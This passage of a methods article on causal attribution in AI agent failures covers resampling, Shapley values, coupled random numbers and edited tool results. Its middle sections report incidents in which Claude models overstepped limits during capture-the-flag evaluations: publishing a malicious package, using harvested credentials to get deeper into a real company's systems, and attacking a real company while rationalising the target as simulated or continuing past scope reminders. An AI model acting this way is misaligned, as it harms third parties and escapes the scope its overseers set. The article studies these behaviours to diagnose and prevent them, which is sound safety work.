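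*ReplayRCA* also tests the shortcut of always blaming the last step. Earlier research that Canale and Soulis cite found that this shortcut agrees with the label 67% to 96% of the time on some benchmarks with human or model labels. They forced one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to choose the last step of every run but let it choose the replacement action. Its score fell 17.1 points, from +45.2 to +28.1. A failure often becomes visible at the last step, but by then it may be too late for one action to fix it.

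A successful repair doesn't show which step originally caused the failure. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, either making it read the policy or correcting the payment can fix the run. Canale and Soulis give credit for either. The replacement step also comes from another model, often a stronger one, so the agent might never have taken it. The score therefore measures how much a good correction helps, not how much harm the agent's own step did compared with its usual behaviour.

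Applying these repair rates to deliberate harm would be risky. An agent that forgot to send an email will usually finish the job once someone else sends it, but an agent carrying out a malicious request may respond to a blocked step by looking for another route.

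## Finding which of several steps mattered

A successful repair shows that changing one step can save a run. Often changing any one of several steps would save it, and whoever writes the incident report still has to identify which of them mattered. Redrawing each step in turn and comparing the effects is unreliable because each redraw also changes the later steps.

### The last step that could still change the outcome

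Suppose an agent names a log file at step 1, decides whether to put customer data in it at step 2, and uploads it to a public site at step 3. It includes the data half the time and always uploads the file. In one run, the data leaked. If an analyst reruns the agent many times from step 1, only half of the new runs leak, because the agent decides about the data afresh each time. Rerunning from step 2 gives the same leak rate. Rerunning from step 3 changes nothing, because the data is already in the file and the agent always uploads it. Judged by the size of the effect, the file name matters as much as the decision to include the data.

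Shah handles this with a *point-of-commitment* rule. The software resamples the run from each step and compares the resulting harm rate with the original run's outcome. The rule selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. This is the last point at which a new decision could still have prevented the harm, and in the example it is step 2. Shah checked the rule on an artificial three-step run whose middle step determines the outcome, and the rule selected that step.

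The step that the rule selects can depend on the number of continuations. If the agent uploaded the file only 90% of the time, redrawing step 3 would have a real effect of 10 percentage points. Ten continuations would usually be too few to detect this effect, and the rule would select the decision about the data. Several hundred would be enough, and the rule would select the upload, even though redrawing the decision has a much larger effect. Setting the smallest effect that counts before running anything would help. Random grading errors can also make a late step look significant, which is one reason to prefer outcomes that a simple program can check, as Shah does.

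### Steps that cause harm only together

Some harms occur only if two things go wrong. Suppose data leaks only if an agent both reads a credential file and later turns on public logging, and that each happens in 30% of redraws. In the run under investigation, the agent did both. Redrawing the read while keeping the logging step cuts the probability of a leak from 100% to 30%, an effect of 70 points. Redrawing the logging step while keeping the read has the same effect. The two effects add up to 140 points, which is more than the leak's 100% probability. The point-of-commitment rule would select only the logging step, because it came later.

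For such cases Shah uses the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. It starts from the probability of harm when some steps keep their original actions and the agent redraws the rest:

| Steps that keep their original action | Probability of a leak |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09 |
| Only the read | 0.30 |
| Only the logging | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

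Keeping the read adds 0.21 if the agent redraws the logging step (0.30 − 0.09) and 0.70 if the logging step is kept (1.00 − 0.30). The Shapley value of the read is the average of these, 0.455. The logging step has the same value, and the two sum to 0.91, the difference between keeping both steps and keeping neither.

These numbers match Shah's own test, an artificial run that ends badly only if two of its three steps fail. If each redraw fails with probability $q$, the exact total is $1 - q^2$, which Shah gives as 0.91, so $q$ was 0.3. The software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for the third, with a sum of 0.909. (The rounded figures for the two steps sum to 0.89, so sampling error must have given the third about 0.02.)

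A run with 20 steps has more than a million combinations of steps to keep or redraw, so Shah estimates the values from a random sample of the orders in which the steps could be fixed, within a set budget. A harder problem is that keeping a late step while redrawing an early one may make no sense. For example, the agent might have to upload a file that it never created in the new version of the run. Shah's test cannot measure how much this matters, because its steps are simple random variables that fit together in any combination.

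### Keeping the later random draws fixed

Mahale removes the distortion differently, by redrawing one step but reusing the original random numbers for everything after it. A later decision then changes only if the redrawn step affects it. Mahale calls the effect measured this way the *common-random-numbers total effect*. Shah uses new random numbers for every later step, which measures the *marginal total effect*.

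The artificial four-step run from earlier sections shows the difference. Steps 0 and 2 are coin flips that influence nothing. Step 1 is a retrieval that returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. Step 3 is a tool call that draws a random number $u_3$ between 0 and 1, copies the retrieval if $u_3$ is below 0.9, and does the opposite otherwise. The outcome score is

$$y = 0.5\,a_1 + 0.5\,a_3$$

where $a_1$ is the retrieval's result and $a_3$ is the tool call's. In the run under study, the retrieval returned 1, $u_3$ was 0.770, the tool call copied the 1, and the score was 1.

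| Step | Role | Effect with later steps redrawn freely | Effect with later random numbers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No influence | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | Decisive retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | No influence | −0.05 | 0 |
| 3 | Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The −0.50 for step 0 comes entirely from redrawing the retrieval as well. If the original random numbers are kept, the retrieval returns 1 again, the tool call copies it again, and the score stays at 1. Redrawing the retrieval gives −0.50 under both measures because it now returns 0 half the time and the score changes with it. Step 2 has an apparent effect of −0.05 only because a free redraw gives the tool call a new 10% chance of doing the opposite.

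Mahale proves that step 0 and the retrieval have identical marginal effects in every run of this chain, so no threshold on effect size can separate them.

The placebo comparison in the previous section gave 0.45 for the size of the retrieval's effect because it averages over what the tool call might do. Fixing the random numbers gives 0.50, the size of the effect in this run, where the tool call copied the retrieval. In the one run in ten where the tool call does the opposite, the retrieval's effect with fixed random numbers is zero, so the average is $0.9 \times 0.50 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.45$.

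That zero is misleading because the retrieval still affects the score by two routes, which cancel. If the tool call always does the opposite of the retrieval, one of them is 1 and the other is 0, so the score is 0.5 whatever the retrieval returns. In Mahale's simulation, the tool call reversed the retrieval in 9.74% of 20,000 runs. Exact cancellation also requires the two routes to have equal weight, and it disappeared at every other weighting Mahale tried. Real runs will rarely cancel exactly, but partial cancellation could still make an important step look minor.

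With the random numbers fixed, a step with no influence always has an effect of zero. An influential step can also have an effect of zero if its influences cancel out or if the step never varied. The change rate would show whether it varied.

As described in the first section, two rules disagreed in 52 of Mahale's 60 simulated runs. In those runs, the point-of-commitment rule chose the tool call, and the rule that picks the step with the largest effect under fixed random numbers chose the retrieval. The chain's equations imply that the tool call reversed the retrieval in the other eight runs. A developer deciding where to put a last approval check would want to know about the tool call, while one who wants to stop bad inputs at the source would want to know about the retrieval.

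### Common random numbers in a language model

Reusing random numbers is straightforward in an artificial chain but much harder in a language model. The software lays the probabilities of the possible next tokens (words or parts of words) end to end between 0 and 1, draws a number in that range and picks the token whose interval contains it. If the context changes slightly, the intervals move, so the same number can pick a different token.

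Suppose for simplicity that there are only three options:

| | Ask | Read | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original context | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Context after a redrawn step | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The random number 0.3 falls in the interval for "read" in the original context but in the interval for "ask" in the new one, even though the probability of "read" has not changed. The two contexts give the same choice for only 60% of possible random numbers.

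A method called *maximal coupling* does better. When the original choice was "ask" or "read", it keeps that choice. When it was "write", it keeps it half the time and otherwise switches to "ask". Each option still has the right probability in the new context, and the two choices now agree 80% of the time. No method can beat this figure, which is $1 - TV$. Here $TV$ is the *total variation distance* between the two sets of probabilities, or half the sum of their absolute differences:

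$$TV = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2$$

The price is an extra pass through the model at each step, because the software needs the probabilities from both contexts.

A large vocabulary makes the difference much greater. Mahale simulated distributions with a total variation distance of 0.18 and between 32 and 100,000 possible tokens. The sampled tokens matched 82% of the time with maximal coupling at every vocabulary size, but between 63% and 0.4% of the time when the random number was reused. Mahale has not tried either method on a real language model, and the figures for reused numbers depend heavily on how the distributions differ.

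Small differences also add up over a long text. Even if the total variation distance were only 0.01 at every token, maximal coupling would produce the same 100 tokens 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$). After the first disagreement the contexts differ more, so further disagreements become more likely. He and colleagues note that the original run may eventually stop constraining the continuation. The analyst is then measuring something close to the marginal effect and should say so.

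The computing infrastructure also adds noise. Mahale cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which running one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. An analyst should therefore measure how often an unchanged replay diverges and not report effects smaller than that rate.

Tools can be random too. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, and continued from each with a fixed script instead of a model. Copies restored from the same state always behaved identically. But when tools failed 20% of the time, the copies behaved differently from the original continuation in 20 of the 24 cases, even though the software had started from the same random seed. The saved states did not record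 the software's position in its random number sequence. Saving that position as well removed every difference. Comparing the copies only with each other would not have revealed the error.

Providers of hosted models may not let users control the random numbers at all. In that case, placebo continuations are the practical substitute.

### Blame assigned by reading the log

In much of the published work on agent failures, a person or a language model reads a finished run and names the step at fault, without rerunning the agent.

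*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the best-known benchmark for finding the step that caused a failure. The paper defines an error as decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success, and the benchmark labels the earliest such error. The definition is causal, but three experts assigned the labels by reading the logs, without rerunning the agents. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first-round labels and settled those by discussion. The definition also assumes that every action after the correction is made correct too, whereas a real agent might make another mistake.

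Language models have become much better at matching these labels since the original study's 14%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra scored 52.4% on the benchmark's shorter, automatically generated runs, and Opus 4.8 scored 39.3% on the longer runs from a hand-built system. Always naming the first step scores 15.9% on the automatically generated runs, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026).

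A higher score means closer agreement with human readers, who may themselves be wrong about causes. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four frontier models to act as judges and mark the mistakes in failed coding runs. To test the judges' labels, they restarted the runs from many intermediate points and estimated the probability of success from each. For 66% of the labels, the probability of success did not drop at the labelled step. Only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. Judges from different model families agreed on the exact step in 21 of 57 cases. The newest judges also flagged mistakes in nearly all of the successful runs they saw (8 of 10 and 10 of 10).

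Many failures may have no decisive step. If an agent had little chance of success from the start, its chances cannot fall much at any one step. *Structural Baselines Matter* found that replay could verify a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks.

He et al. make a related point about process scores, which rate each step of a coding agent's run. Annotators may consistently call a step defective when it had no identifiable effect on the outcome. Checking whether later steps use a step's output is also an unreliable way to tell whether the step mattered. A search that returns nothing gives later steps no content to use, yet it may lead the agent to abandon the correct folder. Reading a long file may add thousands of tokens to the context without changing what the agent does.

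He and colleagues also tested how much a judge's verdict depends on what comes later. A model judged 70 coding runs twice, once in full and once with only the first 60% visible and the outcome hidden. Seeing the full run moved the blame later in 59 of the 70, and the average shift was 54% of the run's length. Some of that shift is automatic, because a judge cannot blame a step it hasn't seen, and picking steps at random would produce an average shift of 20%. The remainder supports the researchers' explanation that later steps are partly consequences of the step being judged, so taking them into account biases the verdict. The judge's choices with the full run visible were not random, since 90% of them were steps that opened or revealed a file the agent was supposed to find, compared with 41% of all steps. He and colleagues do not claim that these choices were wrong, because they ran too few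 replays to establish which steps mattered.

Labels can also reflect the benchmark's design. Pakhomov and Nijkamp looked at 9,199 runs in which an attack on an agent had succeeded, and found that the malicious content had arrived through a service's response in 84.9% of them. Almost the same share of the labelled tasks, 84.6%, delivered the attack that way. After adjustment for the type of attack, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data do not show that service responses are more or less dangerous than the other channel.

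One alternative is to create failures with a known cause. *ReCast* (2026) describes how the larger benchmark Who&When Pro was built this way, by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the example only if the run then failed. This gives the labels a causal basis, but inserted errors can leave traces that a classifier can detect. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each step's reasoning without seeing the rest of the run. It found the inserted error in 95% to 100% of runs from the two agent systems that record their reasoning. In one of those systems, the recorded reasoning almost always stopped right after the error. Models fine-tuned on that system's labels scored nearly 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning for the later steps. Models without the fine-tuning lost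 at most 9 points.

Rerunning the agent does not help much if the test for whether a step mattered is too lenient. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model propose several corrections to a step, and counts the step as responsible if at least one of them turns the failure into a success. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of restarts anyway. With five useless corrections, each tried once, at least one run would succeed 67% of the time ($1 - 0.8^5$), and the step would count as responsible. Comparing the corrections' success rate with that of placebo continuations would avoid this.

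A judge's reading is still useful for deciding which steps to test, since rerunning every step of a long run takes a lot of compute. *DoVer* (2025) treats each explanation drawn from a log as a hypothesis and tests it by editing the agent's plan or instructions and running the system again. On two sets of general assistant tasks, the edits turned 18% to 28% of the failed runs into successes, and the reruns confirmed or refuted most of the hypotheses.

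## Changing what tools return

In many harmful runs, the suspected cause is something the agent read, such as a web page, a file or an error message. An analyst can test that suspicion by restoring the run to just before the agent read it, editing that one tool result and letting the agent continue.

Tool results are a good place to intervene because the model doesn't write them. An edited result only has to be something the environment could plausibly return, whereas a sentence inserted into the agent's reasoning may be off-policy. Models sometimes ignored such sentences in the blackmail experiments. The analyst can also edit a tool result without altering anything else in the prefix. *Bridge Evidence* edits search results and leaves the agent's reasoning alone, partly because a retrieval system controls the results. Likewise, a developer who finds that a certain notice prevents harm can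 add it to the real tool.

Editing a tool's output changes what the agent reads but does not directly set what it believes. Researchers who add evidence that a server is real can measure the effect of that evidence, but they need mediation analysis to find out how much of the effect passes through the agent's belief that the server is real.

### A notice in a folder listing

Consider again a company whose coding agent sometimes opens a credential file. Suppose the agent usually lists a folder before opening anything in it, and the company wants to know whether adding a notice to the listing would prevent misuse. The notice says that the credentials give access to the payments database and that the payments team must approve their use.

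Any extra line might change the agent's behavior, whatever the line says, so the comparison runs get a placebo, a neutral line of the same length in the same place, such as the date of the last backup. The software picks one of the two listings at random when the agent asks for the folder. The company can safely leave out runs that end before this request, because the two versions are identical until then.

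The company also needs to check that the agent noticed the edit. It can count how often the agent's reasoning mentions the notice, or restore some runs just after the listing and ask the agent what the file is for. It should ask in a separate copy of the run, because the question may change what the agent does next. If harm doesn't fall, this check helps show whether the agent overlooked the notice or read it and disregarded it. The company should not use the check to choose which runs to analyse, because selecting runs by something the notice affects would undo the randomisation.

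Finally, the company crosses the edit with prompt intent. It writes 1,000 benign prompts and 1,000 malicious ones and randomises the listing separately within each set. These are invented results:

| Prompt | Harmful with neutral line | Harmful with notice | Effect of the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 60 of 500 (12%) | 15 of 500 (3%) | −9 points |
| Malicious | 200 of 500 (40%) | 240 of 500 (48%) | +8 points |
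| All | 260 of 1,000 (26%) | 255 of 1,000 (25.5%) | −0.5 points |

The notice prevents three-quarters of the harm from benign prompts but makes malicious ones more dangerous. These effects nearly cancel in the bottom row. The 95% confidence intervals for the change in harm rate are about −12 to −6 points for benign prompts and +2 to +14 points for malicious ones. If 2% of the company's real requests are malicious, adding the notice would lower the overall harm rate by about 8.7 points ($0.98 \times 9 - 0.02 \times 8$).

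The increase might come from telling the agent which database the credentials open. The notice both names the database and requires approval, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. An edit that changes a single feature avoids this problem, and here the company could rerun the experiment with a notice that requires approval but doesn't name the database.

The effect of the notice within each row is causal because the software assigned the listing at random. The cause of the difference between the rows is less certain, since the malicious prompts may also be longer or more technical than the benign ones. If the agent refuses most malicious requests before it lists any folder, the malicious row also describes only the remaining requests. A crossed design also needs more runs, because detecting a difference between the two effects takes about four times as many as detecting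 an overall effect of the same size.

### What Anthropic concluded from its models' reasoning

In 2026, Anthropic edited transcripts in this way to find out why its models had attacked real computer systems. The company had first tried reading what the models wrote.

The incidents all happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left access open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes what followed:

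- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into that company's infrastructure.
- Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs, attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target.
- An internal research model attacked a real company after losing contact with its own target. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

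Mythos 5 and the internal model had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic therefore inferred that the two models attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise, and it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. It cautioned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison, but it was somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself.

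In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew the explanation. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness in pursuing the task. (It had found a fourth incident by then, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but had not studied it in the same depth.)

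An experiment can test the July explanation. If a model attacks because it believes the target is simulated, evidence that the target is real should make it attack less. Anthropic cut each transcript at a chosen point, edited the preceding turn or inserted a new one, and sampled new continuations. When a continuation lasted several turns, another Claude model made up the tool results. A language model graded whether the agent still took the action in question.

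### Evidence that the target was real

For Mythos 5, Anthropic chose two early points in a run of about 1,880 actions: action 58, when the model was still exploring what it could reach, and action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the package. Anthropic edited the tool results to add details suggesting either a real system or a simulated one, such as genuine or fake certificate information, then had the model continue for five turns.

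At action 67, signs of a real system led the model to say that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the rate at which it acted outside its sandbox stayed near 45%. Signs of a simulation nearly eliminated remarks about a real target and didn't change the action rate either. At action 58, the model acted outside the sandbox in roughly 74% to 89% of replays, depending on the version, and the differences weren't significant. In one replay, it wrote that it might be looking at the real registry or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

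The rise to 88% shows that the edit affected the model, so the unchanged action rate can't be explained by the model missing the edit. The simulation cues also served as a partial placebo, since they added similar material with the opposite meaning.

How much the model's view of the danger changed is less clear. At the end of the replays, Anthropic asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. Across both points, the model said they might 10% of the time without an edit, 17% with signs of a real system and 3% with signs of a simulation. The error bars were wide, and those for the first two figures overlapped. Mythos 5 may have been willing to say that a server could be real without accepting that anyone would be harmed.

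A much stronger edit did change the model's behaviour. When a tool result included an added line saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never went on to publish the package by its original route. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead. The model had many signs that the target was real, but only an explicit statement stopped it, so its belief about the target could still have mattered in the incident. The experiments rule out only the simpler explanation that it attacked because it had no such signs.

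These results apply to two points early in the run, but the model published the package much later, around action 1,400. When Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model about real-world impact, it acknowledged the possibility up to 88% of the time shortly after it committed to the plan. That rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by the time the model published the package. The same signs of a real system might have had a different effect that late in the run.

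In a related test, Anthropic showed each unaltered tool result from the incident to a separate copy of Mythos 5 with no other context. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, whereas the original reasoning had clearly treated only about 1% of them that way. Some of this gap must come from the method, because the copies had to answer a direct question and the original model was only thinking aloud. In 27% of cases, its reasoning didn't address whether the environment was real. But it had called the results part of a simulation 72% of the time, which the difference in questioning can hardly explain.

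### A reminder that wears off

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 kept going mainly because it had already started. To test this, Anthropic inserted a user message that limited the scope to the systems named in the task, and varied the number of model turns between the message and the point of resampling.

| Turns between the reminder and the resampled action | Replays in which the model stopped |
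|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The company calls this a momentum effect and reports the same pattern in the other two incidents. The 40% needs careful interpretation because the turns after an earlier reminder may have come from the original transcript, in which the model had seen no reminder. If so, inserting one before them creates a history in which the model has already ignored an instruction three times, and the model may simply be continuing that pattern. In a live run, the model would usually have stopped on the first turn after the reminder. The experiment does suggest that an agent that continues past a reminder once becomes harder to stop, and that a single scope statement at the top of a long run may not be enough.

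### Real or permitted?

Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, and said so 89% of the time when asked follow-up questions during the attack. It also said 75% of the time that it had authorisation. Anthropic could therefore edit the evidence on each point separately. To make the target look more real, Anthropic inserted a domain registration record for a business that had existed for years. To make the lack of permission clearer, it added a banner to one of the company's own system outputs, saying that access was not permitted. A stronger version put the prohibition in a message from the user.

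| Edit | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Any action against the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | about 69% |
| Domain record | 50.0% | 16.7% | about 67% |
| Banner forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | about 23% |
| User message forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with 48 replays per condition. If there were 48, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the domain record is about −21 to +17 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The effect of the banner is much clearer, at about −46 points with an interval of −64 to −28.

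The banner also said the system was in production, so it contained a realism cue as well as a prohibition. The domain record helps separate the two effects because it added only a realism cue and made little difference. The drop from 23% to 0% is harder to attribute because the last edit was more forceful than the banner and also came from the user, whom a model has more reason to obey than a website.

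In this case, the experiment largely supports what the model had written. Its reasoning had treated the company as part of the exercise, and evidence against that assumption reduced the attacks. The model questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays. But when asked who had authorised it to attack a real company's system, it admitted every time that nobody had.

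### A model that happened to stop

In July, the most reassuring evidence came from the internal model, which recognised a real company and ended its attack. When Anthropic resampled from that moment and allowed up to 10 more actions, the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays, so the original run had ended well by chance.

Several edits changed this rate. Replacing the company's name with a fictitious one, or making other identifying details look fake, reduced it to zero. The researchers also used *prefills*, which are opening words that they write for the model's reasoning and that the model then continues:

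| Start of the model's reasoning | Replays in which it backed off |
|---|---|
| No prefill | 5.5% |
| Neutral prefill | 14% |
| Prefill saying the situation is real | 100% |
| Prefill saying the internet is simulated | 0% |

The neutral prefill is the placebo, and it raised the rate from 5.5% to 14%. The effect of declaring the situation real is therefore the 86-point difference from the placebo, rather than the 94.5-point difference from the baseline. A prefill edits the model's reasoning, so it may be off-policy. The 100% rate shows what the model does once its reasoning contains a sentence declaring the situation real, but not how often the model would write one. The 5.5% baseline suggests that it rarely reached that conclusion firmly enough to act on it.

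The model rarely backed off within 10 actions, but it might have done so later. If each stretch of 10 actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the chance of it ending within 100 actions would be about 43% ($1 - 0.945^{10}$). If whatever kept the model going in one stretch also kept it going in the next, the attack could have lasted much longer. Anthropic is unsure which is closer to the truth.

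Another edit changed the instructions to say that the model could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. When the researchers resampled from the point where the model's target went down, it gave up within four turns in every replay. When they resampled from its later deliberation about whether the internet was real, it gave up within 10 turns in 40% of replays. They also replayed that deliberation with unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, but without permission to end the task. In those replays, the model never attacked the real systems, but it always looked for other targets that might be simulated. For this model, permission to give up may be more useful than better evidence about its surroundings.

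### How far the replays can be trusted

Anthropic trusts the models' written reasoning and answers to questions more than resampling, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That ranking seems doubtful for causal questions. The mistaken explanation in July came from written reasoning, and the models' answers depended on how researchers asked the questions. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in answer to ordinary follow-up questions and 27% of the time when told its answer was private.

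Anthropic also cautions that inserted text and simulated tool results can't reproduce the original environment perfectly. The replays start partway through a run, so a model may misbehave partly because the transcript already contains misbehaviour. Language models did most of the grading, and Anthropic has more confidence in differences between conditions than in absolute rates. For example, at action 67, Mythos 5 acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of the five-turn replays but went ahead about 77% of the time in a separate single-turn test from the same point, so the two measures evidently count different things.

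Every run in these experiments began with an instruction to attack something, so none of them tested whether the effect of the edits depends on the prompt's intent. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks for an attack. Testing that would require adding the same cues to runs that begin with ordinary requests.

### When every harmful run mentions a simulation

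Starting from scratch avoids inherited misbehaviour. Anthropic built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

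In every harmful run, the model had expressed some belief that the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it encountered were bots or actors. Grouping the runs by stated belief seems to support the July explanation again, since no run without such a belief ended in severe harm.

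The comparison is weaker than it looks because few runs can have lacked a statement of this kind. Mythos 5 caused severe harm in 123 of its 150 runs, which leaves at most 27. Even if all 27 lacked such a statement, finding no harm in them would be compatible with a true harm rate of about 10%. If only five did, the true rate could be as high as 45%.

A larger sample wouldn't settle the direction of cause and effect. The model may attack because it thinks the target is fake, or it may lean towards attacking and then find a justification. An early decision to solve the exercise by any means could also produce both the attack and the justification. Duration is another possible confounder, because an agent that works for longer has more opportunities to mention a simulation and to do harm. The quality of the simulation is also a possible confounder, because an unconvincing scenario gives the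 model good reason to think it's fake. Anthropic acknowledges that the models were right about this.

The category is also very broad. If it includes a model that accepts the infrastructure as real but calls the people bots, it may also include a model that hedges. In the replays from action 67, Mythos 5 often said that the target might be real and acted no less often. A remark that the registry was either real or a very complete simulation could count as doubt about the simulation in one study and as belief in it in the other. So both results can be correct, but only the edited replays show how changing the evidence affects the attacks.

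Anthropic also notes that the newer models took severe actions less often even when they concluded that the environment was fake. But this comparison includes only runs where the model reached that conclusion, and the newer models may reach it only in the least convincing scenarios.

The grouping does support the narrower finding that no model knowingly caused severe harm in these runs while writing that both the systems and the people were real.

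AISI's investigation of its own July incident gives another reason not to treat such statements as an excuse. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the institute's exercise. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to count harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

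### Deleting one document

*Bridge Evidence* makes a simpler edit, deleting one document from a search agent's results. A small model answered 1,000 questions by searching Wikipedia, and the deletions gave 23,322 comparisons. The researchers scored each deletion by its effect on the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns. They also measured each document's static usefulness, meaning how much it improved the answer of a reader who saw only that document and the question.

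The two scores were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.026. For example, one question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. A passage that named the governor but not the party did not by itself help a reader answer the question, but it gave the agent the name to search for next. The paper calls such documents bridge evidence and classifies 35.7% of the documents the agent read this way.

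That percentage is less informative than the correlation. Only 3.3% of the documents had any static usefulness, and 36.85% of all the documents made the run worse when deleted. If the two properties were independent, $0.967 \times 0.3685 = 35.6\%$ of the documents would count as bridge evidence, which is almost exactly what the researchers found, as they point out.

The design also lacks a placebo control. On average, deleting a document made the final answer very slightly better, so the deletions that hurt must have been roughly balanced by others that helped. Some of these effects probably arise because even a small change to the context can easily change what an agent does next. Deleting an irrelevant document, or replaying the run with nothing deleted, would show how many documents appear important only because of this instability.

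The researchers withdrew a finding that the share of bridge documents rose from 22% in two-turn replays to 42% in four-turn replays. The number of turns in the replay is part of the score, since a deletion that makes the agent take longer counts as harmful, so grouping replays by length would produce the whole trend automatically. The trend is therefore not evidence that harder questions depend more on bridge documents.

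### Baseline, rescue and placebo

An inserted message can also test a suspected reason for failure. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave agents long security tasks that required them to find a value, complete other steps and then use the value. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in only 5 of 15 initial runs. It never found the value in nine of those runs and succeeded in five of the other six, so forgetting the value could explain at most one failure. After reading the transcripts, the researchers suspected that the agent was confusing two kinds of network service.

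The experiment used 92 new versions of the task, each run three times. The baseline run had no added message. In the rescue run, a message after the agent's second command explained which service was which, without revealing the value or where to find it. In the placebo run, a message of the same length in lines and bytes appeared at the same point but contained no useful information.

After excluding five pairs because of technical failures, Shao and colleagues found that the agent reached the value in 57 of 87 placebo runs (65.5%) and 83 of 87 rescue runs (95.4%). In 32 pairs, only one of the two runs reached the value, and in 29 of those it was the rescue run. If the message made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in a million.

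The agent reached the value in about 73% of the baseline runs and about 65% of the placebo runs on the same tasks, so an irrelevant message may have been a slight distraction. Comparing the rescue runs with the baseline runs rather than the placebo runs would have given an effect of about 23 points instead of 30, because it would have combined the benefit of the information with any harm from the interruption.

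An edit also has to come before the point at which most runs fail. In an earlier attempt, Shao and colleagues restored the value later in the task, where the agent was supposed to use it. Both runs got that far in only two of five pairs, and all four of those runs succeeded, so they learned almost nothing from the experiment.

They then repeated the whole study with Gemini 3.7 Flash and changed nothing else. The message that had fixed the older model's main problem made the newer model less likely to reach the value, which it did in 90 of 91 placebo runs (98.9%) but only 72 of 91 rescue runs (79.1%). The newer model also often failed after finding the value. From that point it completed the task only 36.1% of the time, compared with 97.6% for the older model.

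## Separating direct effects from effects that pass through a step

Editing a tool result shows how much that result changes the rate of harm, but not how the change happens. A poisoned web page might lead an agent to make a risky plan, or cause harm without one, for example by containing a command that the agent copies. *Mediation analysis* splits the page's total effect between these two routes.

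### One effect and two routes

Suppose an evaluator restores a run many times to the moment before a web page arrives, and each time randomly returns either the suspect page or a neutral one. The agent then writes a plan, a grader marks the plan as risky or not, and the run continues to its end. The agent makes a risky plan in 80% of continuations with the suspect page and 20% with the neutral page. These are the (invented) harm rates:

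| | Risky plan | No risky plan |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect page | 50% | 20% |
| Neutral page | 40% | 10% |

The overall harm rate is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 44\%$ with the suspect page and $0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 16\%$ with the neutral one. The total effect of the page is therefore 28 percentage points.

To split this effect, let $T = 1$ for the suspect page and $T = 0$ for the neutral one, and let $M = 1$ for a risky plan. Let $M(t)$ be the plan the agent would make with page $t$, and $Y(t, m)$ the outcome with page $t$ and plan $m$. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) defines three effects in these terms.

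The *controlled direct effect* is the effect of changing the page while holding the plan at one fixed value in every run:

$$CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m) - Y(0, m)]$$

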